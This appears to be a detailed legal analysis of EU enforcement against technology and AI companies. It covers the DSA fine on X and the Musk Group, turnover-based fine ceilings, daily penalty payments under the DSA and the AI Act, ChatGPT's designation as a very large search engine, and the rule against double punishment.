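In its DSA case against X, the social network that Elon Musk bought in 2022, the Commission has had to decide who counts as the provider. In July 2024 it included X's Irish subsidiary, Musk himself and all the companies he controlled, calling them collectively the "Musk Group". Besides X's own companies, it named the rocket company SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company, the brain-implant firm Neuralink, and xAI, but not the carmaker Tesla.

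X objected that the Commission had designated only the Irish subsidiary as the provider of a very large platform, and that an EU decision binds only its addressees. It pointed out that the DSA imposes its duties on a "provider", not an "undertaking", and that Musk's other companies worked in unrelated markets. It also cited *Sumal*, a 2021 judgment in which the CJEU required a specific link between a subsidiary's business and the infringement.

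In the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the provider had become narrower. It consisted of four parties:

- X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish subsidiary that runs X in the EU;
- X Holdings Corp., which owns that company through other subsidiaries;
- X.AI Holdings Corp., which became the parent of both X and the AI developer xAI in March 2025;
- Elon Musk, as the person who ultimately controls them.

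The Commission addressed the decision to all four and made them jointly and severally liable, so it can demand the whole €120 million from any one of them. It thus treated Musk and the holding company above xAI as part of the provider, but it did not address the decision to SpaceX, Neuralink or The Boring Company.

Because the DSA does not define "provider", the Commission relied on the word's everyday meaning and on the law's purpose. It reasoned that if a subsidiary merely carries out its parent's decisions, the duties must apply to the parent to have any effect. Its evidence of Musk's control included his own posts announcing changes to X's verification badges. It rejected the argument based on *Sumal* because that judgment concerned a subsidiary's liability for its parent's conduct, whereas this case concerned the parents' liability for a subsidiary's conduct.

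Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, concludes that the case made DSA enforcement a matter of corporate governance as well as platform governance. He notes that the US House Judiciary Committee, not the Commission, made this reasoning public when it released the decision in January 2026.

The decision is less clear about turnover than about liability. The European Commission wrote that the ceiling depended on the turnover of the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk", but it did not list the companies in that unit. SpaceX's revenue does not count if the unit consists only of the four parties and the companies below them. If the Merger Regulation's rule on common control applies in full, the turnover includes the revenue of SpaceX and every other company Musk controls.

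The Commission did not have to decide whose turnover counted, because the fine on X was below the 6 percent ceiling even if only X Holdings' turnover was used. X had given it only that figure, and Musk's companies had no joint accounts from which it could take a larger one. The Commission also wrote that the ceiling applies to each breach separately, so the theoretical maximum for the three breaches was 18 percent of turnover.

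Press reports show the difference between a fine's ceiling and its amount. According to Eunews (2025), officials in Brussels said they had considered the nature of the breaches and had not calculated the fine from X's total turnover. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) also reported that Musk's other businesses had not determined the amount. The Commission still described the fine as "sufficiently deterrent" for the whole unit under Musk's control, which is hard to accept because the Commission did not know that unit's turnover.

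X is contesting the fine in court, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*, and X.AI Holdings has brought its own case. X.AI Holdings argues, according to the summary in EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), that nothing in the DSA allows the Commission to extend the term "provider" to everyone linked to a service by shareholdings. It also argues that, even if the single-unit doctrine applied, the Commission failed to show that Musk and the three companies form such a unit.

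A win for X.AI Holdings could free the parent companies and Musk from liability without changing the DSA's ceiling, because the DSA's definition of turnover refers to an undertaking. The AI Act has no such definition, so the same ruling would weaken the Commission's position more there.

### SpaceX and Grok

In February 2026 xAI merged with SpaceX. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) describes xAI as a SpaceX subsidiary and reports that SpaceX warned investors about regulatory risk from the AI Act. Moneywise calculates that Musk would hold about 79 percent of SpaceX's votes after it goes public.

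The merger makes it much easier to count SpaceX's revenue. Before the merger, the Commission would have had to treat Musk personally as the head of one business that spanned rockets and social media. Now it can rely on the ordinary link between a parent company and its subsidiary. It can also use SpaceX's prospectus, which contains the first audited public accounts to include the xAI business, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

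On 26 January 2026, shortly before the merger, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into the risks of Grok's use within X, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. If the investigation leads to a fine, SpaceX's turnover would very probably count towards the 6 percent ceiling. If the Commission instead fined xAI under the AI Act as the provider of the Grok models, SpaceX's turnover would count towards the 3 percent ceiling only on the broad reading of Article 101. Investors face a similar uncertainty about market bans. The Jerusalem Post reported that it was unclear whether regulators could exclude all of SpaceX from a market or only xAI.

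### The preceding financial year

Both laws use turnover from "the preceding financial year". In its December 2025 decision in the X case, the European Commission took this to mean the last financial year before the decision, so it used 2024. Article 101 of the AI Act does not specify what the year must precede, but the Commission will probably read it the same way.

A financial year is the company's own accounting year. Microsoft's ends on 30 June, so for a decision in December 2026 the Commission would use its turnover for the year to June 2026. For a developer whose accounts follow the calendar year, the Commission would use turnover for 2025.

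The lag makes little difference to a company with steady revenue, but it can transform the ceiling for one that is growing fast. Suppose a developer's turnover rises from €10 billion in 2026 to €40 billion in 2027:

| Date of the decision | Year that counts | Turnover | 3% ceiling | 6% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 2026 | €10 billion | €0.3 billion | €0.6 billion |
| January 2028 | 2027 | €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €2.4 billion |

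The Commission could fine the developer four times as much if it waited from December to January. In money terms, the 3 percent ceiling in January is also twice the 6 percent ceiling in December, so the date of the decision affects this company's maximum fine more than the choice of law does.

The lag also lowers the ceiling as a share of what the company is earning when it receives the fine. In December 2027 the ceiling of €0.3 billion is 3 percent of the previous year's turnover but only 0.75 percent of the current year's:

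3% ÷ (€40 billion ÷ €10 billion) = 0.75%

The effect reverses for a company in decline. If turnover fell from €40 billion to €10 billion, the ceiling in the year of the fall would still be €1.2 billion, or 12 percent of that year's turnover.

### Decisions that come years after the breach

The reference year depends on the date of the decision, so the ceiling can have little to do with the company's size when it broke the law. X's breaches began in August 2023 and were continuing when the Commission fined it more than two years later. For model providers the delay could be much longer, because the limitation period can last up to ten years.

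A start-up that breaches the AI Act when its annual turnover is €50 million could be fined at most €15 million if the Commission decides promptly. If the Commission decided five years later, after turnover had reached €20 billion, the ceiling would be €600 million, or 12 times the company's turnover at the time of the breach. The Commission would still have to keep the fine in proportion to the original conduct, but the ceiling would no longer protect the company.

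A slow investigation usually benefits the company being investigated. If the company is a fast-growing developer, delay also raises the ceiling on its fine, although growth makes any given fine easier to pay. The Commission chooses when to adopt its decision, so it could wait for a new financial year. If that were its only reason for delaying, the company would probably raise the point in court.

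The Commission held X.AI Holdings liable for breaches dating back to August 2023, although the company became X's ultimate corporate parent only in March 2025. In its case, summarised on EUR-Lex, X.AI Holdings objects that it did not exist for part of that period. The Commission also treated X.AI Holdings' turnover as relevant to a ceiling based on figures for 2024, before the company owned X. On the same approach, if a large company bought a small AI developer, the buyer's turnover could count towards the ceiling for breaches the developer committed before the sale.

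A developer that lost most of its customers or sold its main business before the decision might have almost no turnover in the year that counts. Only the AI Act's €15 million alternative would then keep its fine ceiling from falling close to zero.

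## Penalties that accrue by the day

A periodic penalty payment grows with each day a company disobeys an order and is meant to make it comply, whereas a fine punishes past conduct. The DSA lets the Commission impose these payments on very large platforms. Since the summer of 2026, the AI Act has also allowed them for some AI systems, but it does not clearly allow them against providers of general-purpose models.

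Suppose an unlawful practice earns a platform €2 million a day. Once the Commission has fined the company €200 million, the company owes that sum whether or not it stops, so its only financial reason to stop is the risk of another fine. If it also had to pay €3 million for each further day of the practice, it would lose €1 million a day by continuing. But if the practice earned €4 million a day, the company would still gain €1 million a day after paying the penalty.

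Daily penalties are useful only while the company can still correct the breach. The Commission can use them to press a company to hand over a document or redesign a service, but it would need a fine for a breach that is already over, such as poor security that let someone steal a model's weights last year.

### The orders that daily payments can back

Article 76 of the DSA, in the text that the Council of the European Union published, lets the Commission impose daily payments to make a company:

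- supply correct and complete information that the Commission has demanded by formal decision;
- submit to an inspection;
- comply with interim measures;
- keep a commitment that the Commission has made binding;
- comply with a non-compliance decision, including any action plan it requires.

The Commission can impose periodic penalty payments without proving intent or negligence, which it must prove for a fine. It can also impose them on outsiders who hold relevant information, such as a platform's auditors.

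The list omits monitoring orders, which the Commission can use to demand access to a platform's databases and algorithms. A platform that refuses such an order risks a fine of up to 1 percent of turnover but no daily payments. The Commission can probably get around this by asking for the same material in a formal information decision or during an inspection, both of which it can enforce with daily payments.

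A platform that has breached its special duties, such as the duty to reduce systemic risks, must propose an action plan. The board of national regulators has a month to comment on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether it is good enough. The Commission can impose daily penalties if the platform misses the deadline, proposes too little or carries out the plan badly. A company that hasn't refused outright to comply could therefore still have to pay because it and the Commission disagree about what remedy is adequate.

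The payments run from a date the Commission sets in its decision, so the Commission can allow the company a final grace period. As with a fine, the Commission must first send preliminary findings and let the company reply. If the company later complies, the Commission may set the final sum below the amount accrued. Article 76 gives no formula for this reduction, so a company that delays for months cannot count on receiving one.

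Article 76 limits the daily rate but not the total, so the payments can eventually exceed the 6 percent ceiling on fines. They come on top of any fine for the original breach. The Commission would normally have to impose these payments before turning to its last resort, a court order restricting access to the service.

### Five percent of what?

Article 76 limits the penalty for each day to "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", based on the previous year's accounts. Some commentators have taken this to mean 5 percent of annual turnover for every day of delay, which the grammar allows because "average daily" could describe only "income". But "average daily" could also describe turnover, which would make the limit 5 percent of what the company takes in on an average day. The first reading gives a limit 365 times as high as the second.

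The German version, on EUR-Lex (2022), does not clarify the wording and looks like a faithful translation of a muddled phrase. It puts "average" before both turnover and income, but still calls the turnover annual. A company has only one annual turnover in a given financial year, so an "average annual turnover" for that year makes little sense.

Other provisions clearly support the lower limit. Article 52 of the DSA, on national penalties for smaller services, caps daily payments at 5 percent of "average daily worldwide turnover or income". National laws follow it. DLA Piper (2024) reports the same formula in Belgium's federal rules, and the Irish Statute Book's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024) sets a limit of 5 percent of the provider's average daily turnover. Article 31 of the DMA, which the EU adopted in the same year as the DSA, also uses average daily worldwide turnover, according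 to the copy in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*.

The higher limit would also have implausible consequences. A platform with an annual turnover of €40 billion could owe €2 billion a day, which would add up to its entire annual turnover in 20 days. If it withheld a document, it would face a fine of at most 1 percent of turnover but a daily payment of up to five times that amount.

The average-daily reading is very probably right, and the calculations below use it, but no EU court has settled the question. A defender of the higher limit could argue that the difference in wording between Articles 52 and 76 of the same law must be intentional. The legislators also repeated the odd wording when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, although they could have corrected it. But copying is a more likely explanation than a deliberate decision to let the Commission take a company's annual revenue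 in three weeks.

### How fast the payments add up

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is about €5.5 million a day:

€40 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ €5.5 million

The time the payments take to match a fine does not depend on the company's size, because both are shares of its turnover. At the maximum rate, they match a 3 percent fine after 219 days and a 6 percent fine after 438 days:

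3% ÷ 5% × 365 = 219 days

6% ÷ 5% × 365 = 438 days

| Days of disobedience | Maximum total at €40 billion turnover | Share of annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €5.5 million | 0.014% |
| 30 | €164 million | 0.4% |
| 73 | €400 million | 1% |
| 219 | €1.2 billion | 3% |
| 365 | €2 billion | 5% |
| 438 | €2.4 billion | 6% |

The payments are fairly mild at first. A company that delays for a month pays at most 0.4 percent of its annual turnover, which may be worth paying if the month includes an important product launch or an election. Over a year, the maximum is 5 percent, which would be a heavy cost for a company with thin profit margins.

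### The missing power in Article 101

Article 101 of the AI Act, on fines for model providers, mentions periodic penalty payments only once. In the European Commission's edition, the sentence on how to set the amount begins "In fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The title, the opening sentence and the paragraphs on proportionality and on review by the Court of Justice cover only fines. The Article sets no daily rate or start date for the payments and does not list the orders they could enforce.

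The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 adds to the confusion about periodic penalty payments. Its rules on time limits mention "fines or periodic penalty payments" several times, for example in listing the steps that restart the limitation period. But its preamble describes only a power to fine, and the Article that sets the five-year limitation period covers only decisions "fining" a provider.

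The Act could be read as implying a power to impose daily payments, because the words in Article 101 would otherwise have no effect, and courts prefer not to treat part of a law as meaningless. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces, also describes the duties of model providers as enforceable "inter alia, by means of fines", which leaves room for other tools. However, the Act has several other tools for models, including requests to withdraw one from the market, so the preamble's wording makes sense without daily payments.

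On a more modest reading, the Commission can calculate an ordinary fine by the day. It could set a rate for each day of a provider's refusal, multiply it by the number of days and stay below the ceiling of 3 percent or €15 million. The Commission can probably do this anyway, because Article 101 makes duration a factor in the amount. But it would calculate the fine at the end of the case, so the company could not watch the amount grow during its refusal.

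The phrase is more likely a drafting error. Article 101 resembles the DSA's provisions on fines, and the implementing regulation's rules on time limits follow the DSA's almost word for word, so the reference to daily payments was probably copied with other text from the DSA. Article 101 is carelessly drafted elsewhere too. The sentence after the one on daily payments omits the verb "take", so it says the Commission shall "also into account" a provider's commitments.

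The principle that companies should know from the law what penalty they risk also counts against an implied power. A court that inferred the power from half a sentence would also have to invent its limit. The amendments of July 2026 further weaken the case for inferring it, because the legislators wrote out a full power to impose daily payments for certain AI systems but left Article 101 unchanged.

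The implementing regulation cannot fill the gap, because the Commission cannot use such a regulation to give itself a power that the Act withholds. The technology industry association CCIA Europe made this argument about another part of the draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), objecting that the Act gives the Commission no power to order interim measures against model providers. The Commission evidently disagreed, since it kept those measures in the final text. The industry's case would be stronger for daily payments, which the regulation mentions only in passing and does not purport to create.

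The legislators may also have left the power out on purpose. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act, unlike the DSA and the DMA, generally gives the Commission no direct power to conduct interviews or inspections. Lighter powers over models would also fit with the Council presidency's 2023 description of model providers' duties as "very limited". But this would explain only why the power is missing, not the stray reference to it.

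### A further fine as a substitute

The Commission can fine a model provider for ignoring a request under Article 93, such as a request to restrict a dangerous model, even if it has already fined the provider for the original breach.

A fine takes longer to impose than a daily payment, because the Commission has to complete the full fining procedure. It also has to show intent or negligence, although that should be easy when a provider has ignored a written request. If the provider still refuses, the Commission has to start again, and the provider might object that it has already been fined for the same refusal. The Commission could respond by fining it only for the period after the first decision, or by issuing a new request and treating non-compliance with it as a new breach. No case has tested either approach.

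For a large provider, a 3 percent fine equals 219 days of maximum daily penalty payments under the DSA. To match those payments against a provider that kept refusing to comply, the Commission would have to impose a full 3 percent fine about every seven months. It has never acted nearly that fast under the DSA, where it took two years to fine X after opening proceedings.

The comparison is different for a small provider because of the €15 million alternative. Under the DSA's formula, a company with a turnover of €20 million would owe at most about €2,700 a day, and would take 15 years to reach €15 million. If the Commission could justify a fine anywhere near its ceiling, a small provider would fear that fine far more than daily payments.

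The gap therefore matters most when a case is urgent and the developer is large. If the AI Office needs access to a model to find out whether it is dangerous, a wealthy provider could delay for several weeks while its lawyers argue about the terms, without incurring a daily penalty. The provider would still risk a fine of up to 3 percent later, and the Commission could try to keep the model off the market with an interim order. But the Commission has no express power to enforce that order with a fine or a daily payment.

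### Daily payments for AI systems

The new Article 75c of the AI Act contains the power that Article 101 lacks. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the official text of the amendments, limits this power to AI systems that the AI Office supervises itself, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those that are part of a very large platform. The AI Office can impose payments of up to 5 percent "of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", the same awkward phrase as in the DSA.

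Daily penalties can be used to make a company submit to an investigation, answer a formal information request, allow an inspection, and answer questions correctly and completely during it. They can also be used to enforce a non-compliance decision, a binding commitment, or an order under the EU's general product-safety rules to take corrective action, such as withdrawing a product from sale.

| Type of order | Very large platforms (DSA) | AI systems under Article 75c | General-purpose AI models |
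|---|---|---|---|
| Formal information request | Yes | Yes | No express power |
| Inspection | Yes | Yes | No express power |
| Interim measures | Yes | Not listed separately | No express power |
| Binding commitment | Yes | Yes | No express power |
| Non-compliance decision | Yes | Yes | No such decision exists |
| Withdrawal from the market | Not listed separately | Yes | No express power |

Article 75c requires the payments to be "effective and proportionate", but omits "dissuasive", which EU laws usually also require of fines. The omission fits the purpose of the payments, which is to make one company comply rather than to deter others. The Article does not repeat the DSA's rule that the Commission may reduce the final sum once the company has complied. The AI Office could presumably still reduce it because the payments must be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce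 or increase the payment. The money goes into the EU budget.

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. They set no separate start date for Article 75c, and the AI Act's general date of application is 2 August 2026, so the AI Office has had the power to impose daily penalties since then at the latest. It can use them to enforce information requests and inspections, and against prohibited practices, which since 2 December 2026 have included supplying systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. It cannot use them to enforce the main rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet.

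Oddly, a company that develops a model and runs a chatbot on it can face a penalty for each day it is late in handing over documents the AI Office has formally demanded about the chatbot. If the documents are about the model, the company pays nothing for the delay until the Commission has completed a case and imposed a fine.

The AI Office might use its powers over the chatbot to request information about the model, but the request must have a legal basis in its supervision of the chatbot. Many documents, such as safety tests, concern both, and the amendments allow the AI Office to use what it collects for any purpose under the AI Act. If it used these powers to demand model weights, however, the company would have good reason to object that the AI Office was avoiding the limits on its powers over models.

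### The Microsoft precedent

The Commission's best-known use of daily payments was against Microsoft, under EU competition law. In March 2004 it fined the company €497 million for abusing the dominant position of Windows. It also ordered Microsoft to give rivals, on reasonable terms, the technical information their server software needed to work smoothly with Windows computers.

Microsoft supplied documentation that the Commission considered unusable. In November 2005, the Commission threatened the company with penalties of up to €2 million a day from 15 December. Microsoft was still in breach in July 2006, so the Commission imposed a first penalty of €280.5 million (€1.5 million for each of 187 days) and raised the maximum for the following period to €3 million a day.

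In February 2008 the Commission imposed a further penalty of €899 million on Microsoft for charging rivals unreasonable royalties for 488 days, until 21 October 2007. Microsoft had first asked for 2.98 percent of a rival's product revenue for the information alone, but by the end it was charging a flat fee of €10,000.

Microsoft challenged the second sum, arguing in part that the Commission should have told it what price was reasonable before penalising it. The General Court rejected that argument in *Microsoft v Commission* (Case T-167/08, 2012), but lowered the payment to €860 million because the Commission had earlier accepted that Microsoft could keep some restrictions on open-source developers until the Court had ruled on the main case. The ruling should help the Commission if a platform argues under the DSA that nobody told it exactly which measures would be enough.

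The daily payments totalled about €1.14 billion, more than twice the original fine. They were still well below the legal limit, also 5 percent of average daily turnover. Microsoft's revenue was about $40 billion in its 2005 financial year, so the limit was about $5.5 million a day. The first rate of €1.5 million was roughly a third of that.

Microsoft took 22 months to comply after the daily payments began to accrue. It made its final concession in October 2007, a month after losing its main court case, so the judgment may have influenced it as much as the money did. The payments may have done more to make delay expensive than to end it. The Commission might have had faster results with a rate closer to the limit.

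### Threats under the DSA and the DMA

By the end of 2025 the Commission had threatened daily payments under both the DSA and the DMA but had not imposed any.

An early threat of daily payments under the DSA concerned TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. In April 2024 TikTok missed a deadline to send the Commission its assessment of the app's risks. The Commission then demanded the document by formal decision, warned of fines and daily payments, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards in the EU. Within days, TikTok supplied the document and suspended the rewards itself. The threat of suspension was probably a stronger motive than the financial penalties, since a suspension would have ended the rewards anyway.

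When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it gave the company 60 working days to explain how it would correct its verification badges, and 90 working days to submit an action plan on its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It warned that X could face daily payments if it did not comply.

When the Commission fined Apple and Meta under the DMA in April 2025, it gave them 60 days to comply and threatened daily payments if they did not. Apple announced new App Store terms as the deadline expired. The Commission warned Meta in June that payments could start, but kept negotiating for another five months without imposing them. Their dispute over personalised advertising lasted until December, when Meta undertook to offer users a new choice from January 2026.

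## Companies that fall under both laws

Google, Meta and Microsoft have faced both ceilings since the AI Act began to apply to their models, because they already ran very large platforms. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated the chatbot ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI therefore provides a model, an AI system built on that model and a designated search engine, and each role has its own fine ceiling.

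### ChatGPT as a search engine

The designation depended on a number that OpenAI had published. The European Commission's list of designated services shows ChatGPT with an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. This figure covers only ChatGPT's search function, in the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's help page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, reports an average of 185.6 million for the six months to September. The other two designated search engines are Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million.

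The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it answers users' questions partly by searching the web. It could have chosen the other category, online platform, which covers services that host users' content. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* points out that hosts are generally not liable for what users upload, so the platform label might have helped OpenAI argue that it was not responsible for its own model's answers. Before the decision, a Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

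It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, because the Commission had not published the decision by early November. On a narrow reading, it covers only answers that draw on a web search. In The Next Web's example, a user asks for the names of candidates in a local election and then discusses whom to vote for; the DSA's strictest duties should cover the request for names but may not cover the discussion. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, has objected that risks such as emotional dependency on the chatbot fall outside those duties.

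Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe a broader reading in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", which they argue could include the chat function. They add that OpenAI would have to examine the model's design and training in any case, because these affect the search results. That argument works well for a fault in the model that shows up in search answers, but is weaker for a harm that arises only in long private conversations.

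The scope of the designation determines which breaches OpenAI can be fined for, but it does not change the maximum fine. Even on the narrow reading, a breach in the search function could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover, including revenue from products unrelated to search.

Reports also differ on when OpenAI must comply. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) gives the end of November, and *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the end of December. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". As of 5 December 2026, it therefore cannot yet fine OpenAI for breaching the special duties of very large search engines. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine,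 the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines since 2024.

### Who supervises an AI system

National authorities supervise most AI systems under the AI Act. Article 75, as amended in July 2026, makes the AI Office solely responsible for two groups:

- systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, or from another company in the same undertaking;
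- systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine.

Anthropic's Claude chatbot belongs to the first group because Anthropic also develops the model. If Zalando put a shopping assistant on its website, the assistant would belong to the second group, regardless of who made the model. ChatGPT belongs to the first group and, at least for its search function, also to the second. A start-up's chatbot that runs on another company's model belongs to neither group, so a national authority supervises it.

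The first group has several exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for use in the administration of justice.

CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* presents these as exceptions to all of the AI Office's responsibilities, but in the official text from the European Parliament and Council of the EU, they apply only to the first group. Read literally, that text would have the AI Office supervise even a medical AI system if the system were part of a very large platform.

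The AI Office is responsible for supervising the companies that provide these systems, but not most of their business customers. If a bank uses ChatGPT to answer letters, a national authority supervises the bank's use of it. A national authority that suspects OpenAI of a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

The amended Article 75 uses the word "undertaking", but Article 101 does not. Companies can cite this difference as another argument that a parent's turnover does not count towards the fine ceiling for general-purpose AI providers.

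### Fines of 7, 3 or 1 percent

Article 75c lets the AI Office impose fines for AI systems at the levels in Article 99. Each ceiling is the higher of the two amounts, except for smaller companies, which have the reliefs already described.

| Breach concerning an AI system | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | 7% or €35 million |
| Breach of another duty, a formal order or a binding commitment | 3% or €15 million |
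| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 1% or €7.5 million |

Under these tiers, a company that ignores a formal demand for information about its chatbot risks a fine of up to 3 percent, because it has disobeyed an order. Oddly, a company that sends a false answer risks only up to 1 percent, although the ceiling for a false answer about the underlying model is again 3 percent.

Besides the fine, the AI Office can charge the company the full cost of investigating a breach. The Office must also publish its decisions, including the company's name and the penalty.

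The 3 percent tier has limited reach for now because the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. It does cover transparency duties, such as the duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video as artificial. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with that duty.

The AI Act's highest fine tier, 7 percent, exceeds the DSA's ceiling and can apply to general-purpose products. The new ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent covers apps designed for that purpose. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU, it also covers systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider of an ordinary image generator could therefore face the 7 percent ceiling if it neglects its filters.

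### Which developers face which fines

All the main developers that sell models and run their own chatbots in the EU fall under the AI Act in both roles. They also handle personal data, so the GDPR's 4 percent ceiling applies to them. The DSA's special duties apply only to some of them, as the European Commission's list of 6 November 2026 shows.

| Developer | Designated services and their declared monthly EU users |
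|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT (159.1 million) |
| Google | YouTube (416.6 million), Google Search (364 million), Google Play (284.6 million), Google Maps (275.6 million), Google Shopping (70.8 million) |
| Meta | Facebook (259 million), Instagram (259 million), WhatsApp (51.7 million) |
| Microsoft | Bing (119 million), LinkedIn (45.2 million logged in) |
| xAI | X (115.1 million) |
| Anthropic | None |
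| Mistral | None |

Google, Meta and Microsoft are also gatekeepers under the DMA, which caps fines at 10 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could become a gatekeeper too, because the DMA covers search engines and the Commission now treats ChatGPT as a search engine.

The Commission designates services, not companies or models. The Gemini app, Meta AI and Grok are not on the list separately, but AI features inside a designated service fall under the DSA as part of that service, such as the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using its right to data under the DSA to investigate whether these summaries take readers away from news sites. The DSA's special duties can thus apply to a Google model in Google Search but not to the same model in the Gemini app.

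For now, the Commission can fine Anthropic and Mistral under the AI Act but not as providers of very large platforms. The Commission's reasoning about ChatGPT would apply to any assistant that searches the web and has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An assistant with fewer users might still count as an ordinary search engine, and a national regulator could then fine its provider up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA's general duties.

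Companies report their own user numbers, and the Commission reserves the right to question how they count. A developer that wants to avoid designation has a reason to define its search function narrowly and count only the people who used it.

### One dangerous answer, two breaches

Suppose in March 2027 a user asks ChatGPT to search for information about a nerve agent. The model finds several scientific papers and supplies the steps they leave out, so the user gets working instructions.

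Under the AI Act, OpenAI has to test the model for such abilities and reduce the risk they pose. According to Recital 114 in the Act's preamble, these duties apply whether a provider offers the model on its own or inside a product, so OpenAI could not defend itself by blaming the search function. If it had tested the model carelessly, the ceiling for the fine would be 3 percent.

Under the DSA, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of the search service, including those to public security. If it had overlooked weapons instructions or done too little to block them, the fine ceiling would be 6 percent. In both cases the Commission would be fining OpenAI for inadequate precautions, not for the answer itself.

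OpenAI would probably not face a third fine for ChatGPT as an AI system, because giving such an answer is not itself a prohibited practice and the high-risk rules would not yet apply.

Neither law sets a joint ceiling, so the two maximums can in principle be added together. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

3% × €20 billion + 6% × €20 billion = €600 million + €1.2 billion = €1.8 billion

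OpenAI would have an argument against the first fine. According to Recital 118 of the AI Act, a model inside a designated platform or search engine is subject to the DSA's risk-management rules, so the corresponding duties under the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled". CMPF, a media research centre, notes that this presumption does not cover risks outside the DSA's scope. OpenAI could reply that the DSA already covers threats to public security.

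This defence looks fairly weak. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create an exemption, and it would be strange to presume that a company had managed a risk properly after the Commission had found the opposite under the DSA. The presumption applies only to the extent that the model is part of the designated service, so if OpenAI sold the same model to other businesses, it would still have to test the model for them.

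### The rule against double punishment

Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids authorities to try or punish anyone twice for the same offence, a rule known as *ne bis in idem*. The rule also covers administrative fines if they are criminal in nature, which depends partly on their purpose and severity. Fines of several percent of worldwide turnover very probably qualify, but daily penalties may not, because they are meant to make a company comply.

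*bpost* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains when two authorities can fine a company for the same conduct. Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million in 2011 for discounts that it said discriminated between customers. In 2012 the competition authority fined bpost €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discounts. A Brussels court later annulled the first fine after finding no discrimination, and bpost argued that the second case violated its right not to be punished twice.

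The CJEU held that the protection applies if there is a final decision on the merits and the other case concerns the same facts. The facts must be identical, not just similar, which means the same offender and events that are "inextricably linked together in time and space". Earlier competition cases had also required both laws to protect the same interest, but the Court dropped that condition, so companies can now invoke the protection more easily.

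Even when the facts are identical, a second fine can be lawful if:

- it comes under a different law with a different objective;
- clear rules allow the company to foresee that it may face both cases and that the authorities will coordinate;
- the authorities do coordinate and act within a short time of each other;
- the total punishment fits the seriousness of the conduct.

The Court thought the 17 months between the two Belgian decisions were short enough for a complex investigation. The second fine was about 16 times the first, but the Court did not consider it disproportionate merely because it was larger. The competition authority had taken the first fine into account.

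The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided *Nordzucker*, a case about a sugar cartel, on the same day. *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (CJEU, 2022) summarises both judgments. Germany's competition authority had fined the producer Südzucker €195.5 million, in a decision that mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. Austria's authority then sought its own fine, partly on the basis of the same call. The CJEU held that the Austrian authority could proceed unless the German decision was based on the cartel's anticompetitive object or effects in Austria. The German decision's mention of the call was not enough to prevent a second fine.

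### How far the rule limits parallel fines

In the nerve-agent example, the Commission would probably argue that the two breaches involve different facts. OpenAI tested the model before releasing it and later assessed the search service, perhaps with different staff and documents. By analogy with *Nordzucker*, a DSA decision could mention the poor testing as background without preventing a fine for it under the AI Act. But if OpenAI had used one flawed risk assessment for both purposes, it could plausibly argue that the facts were identical.

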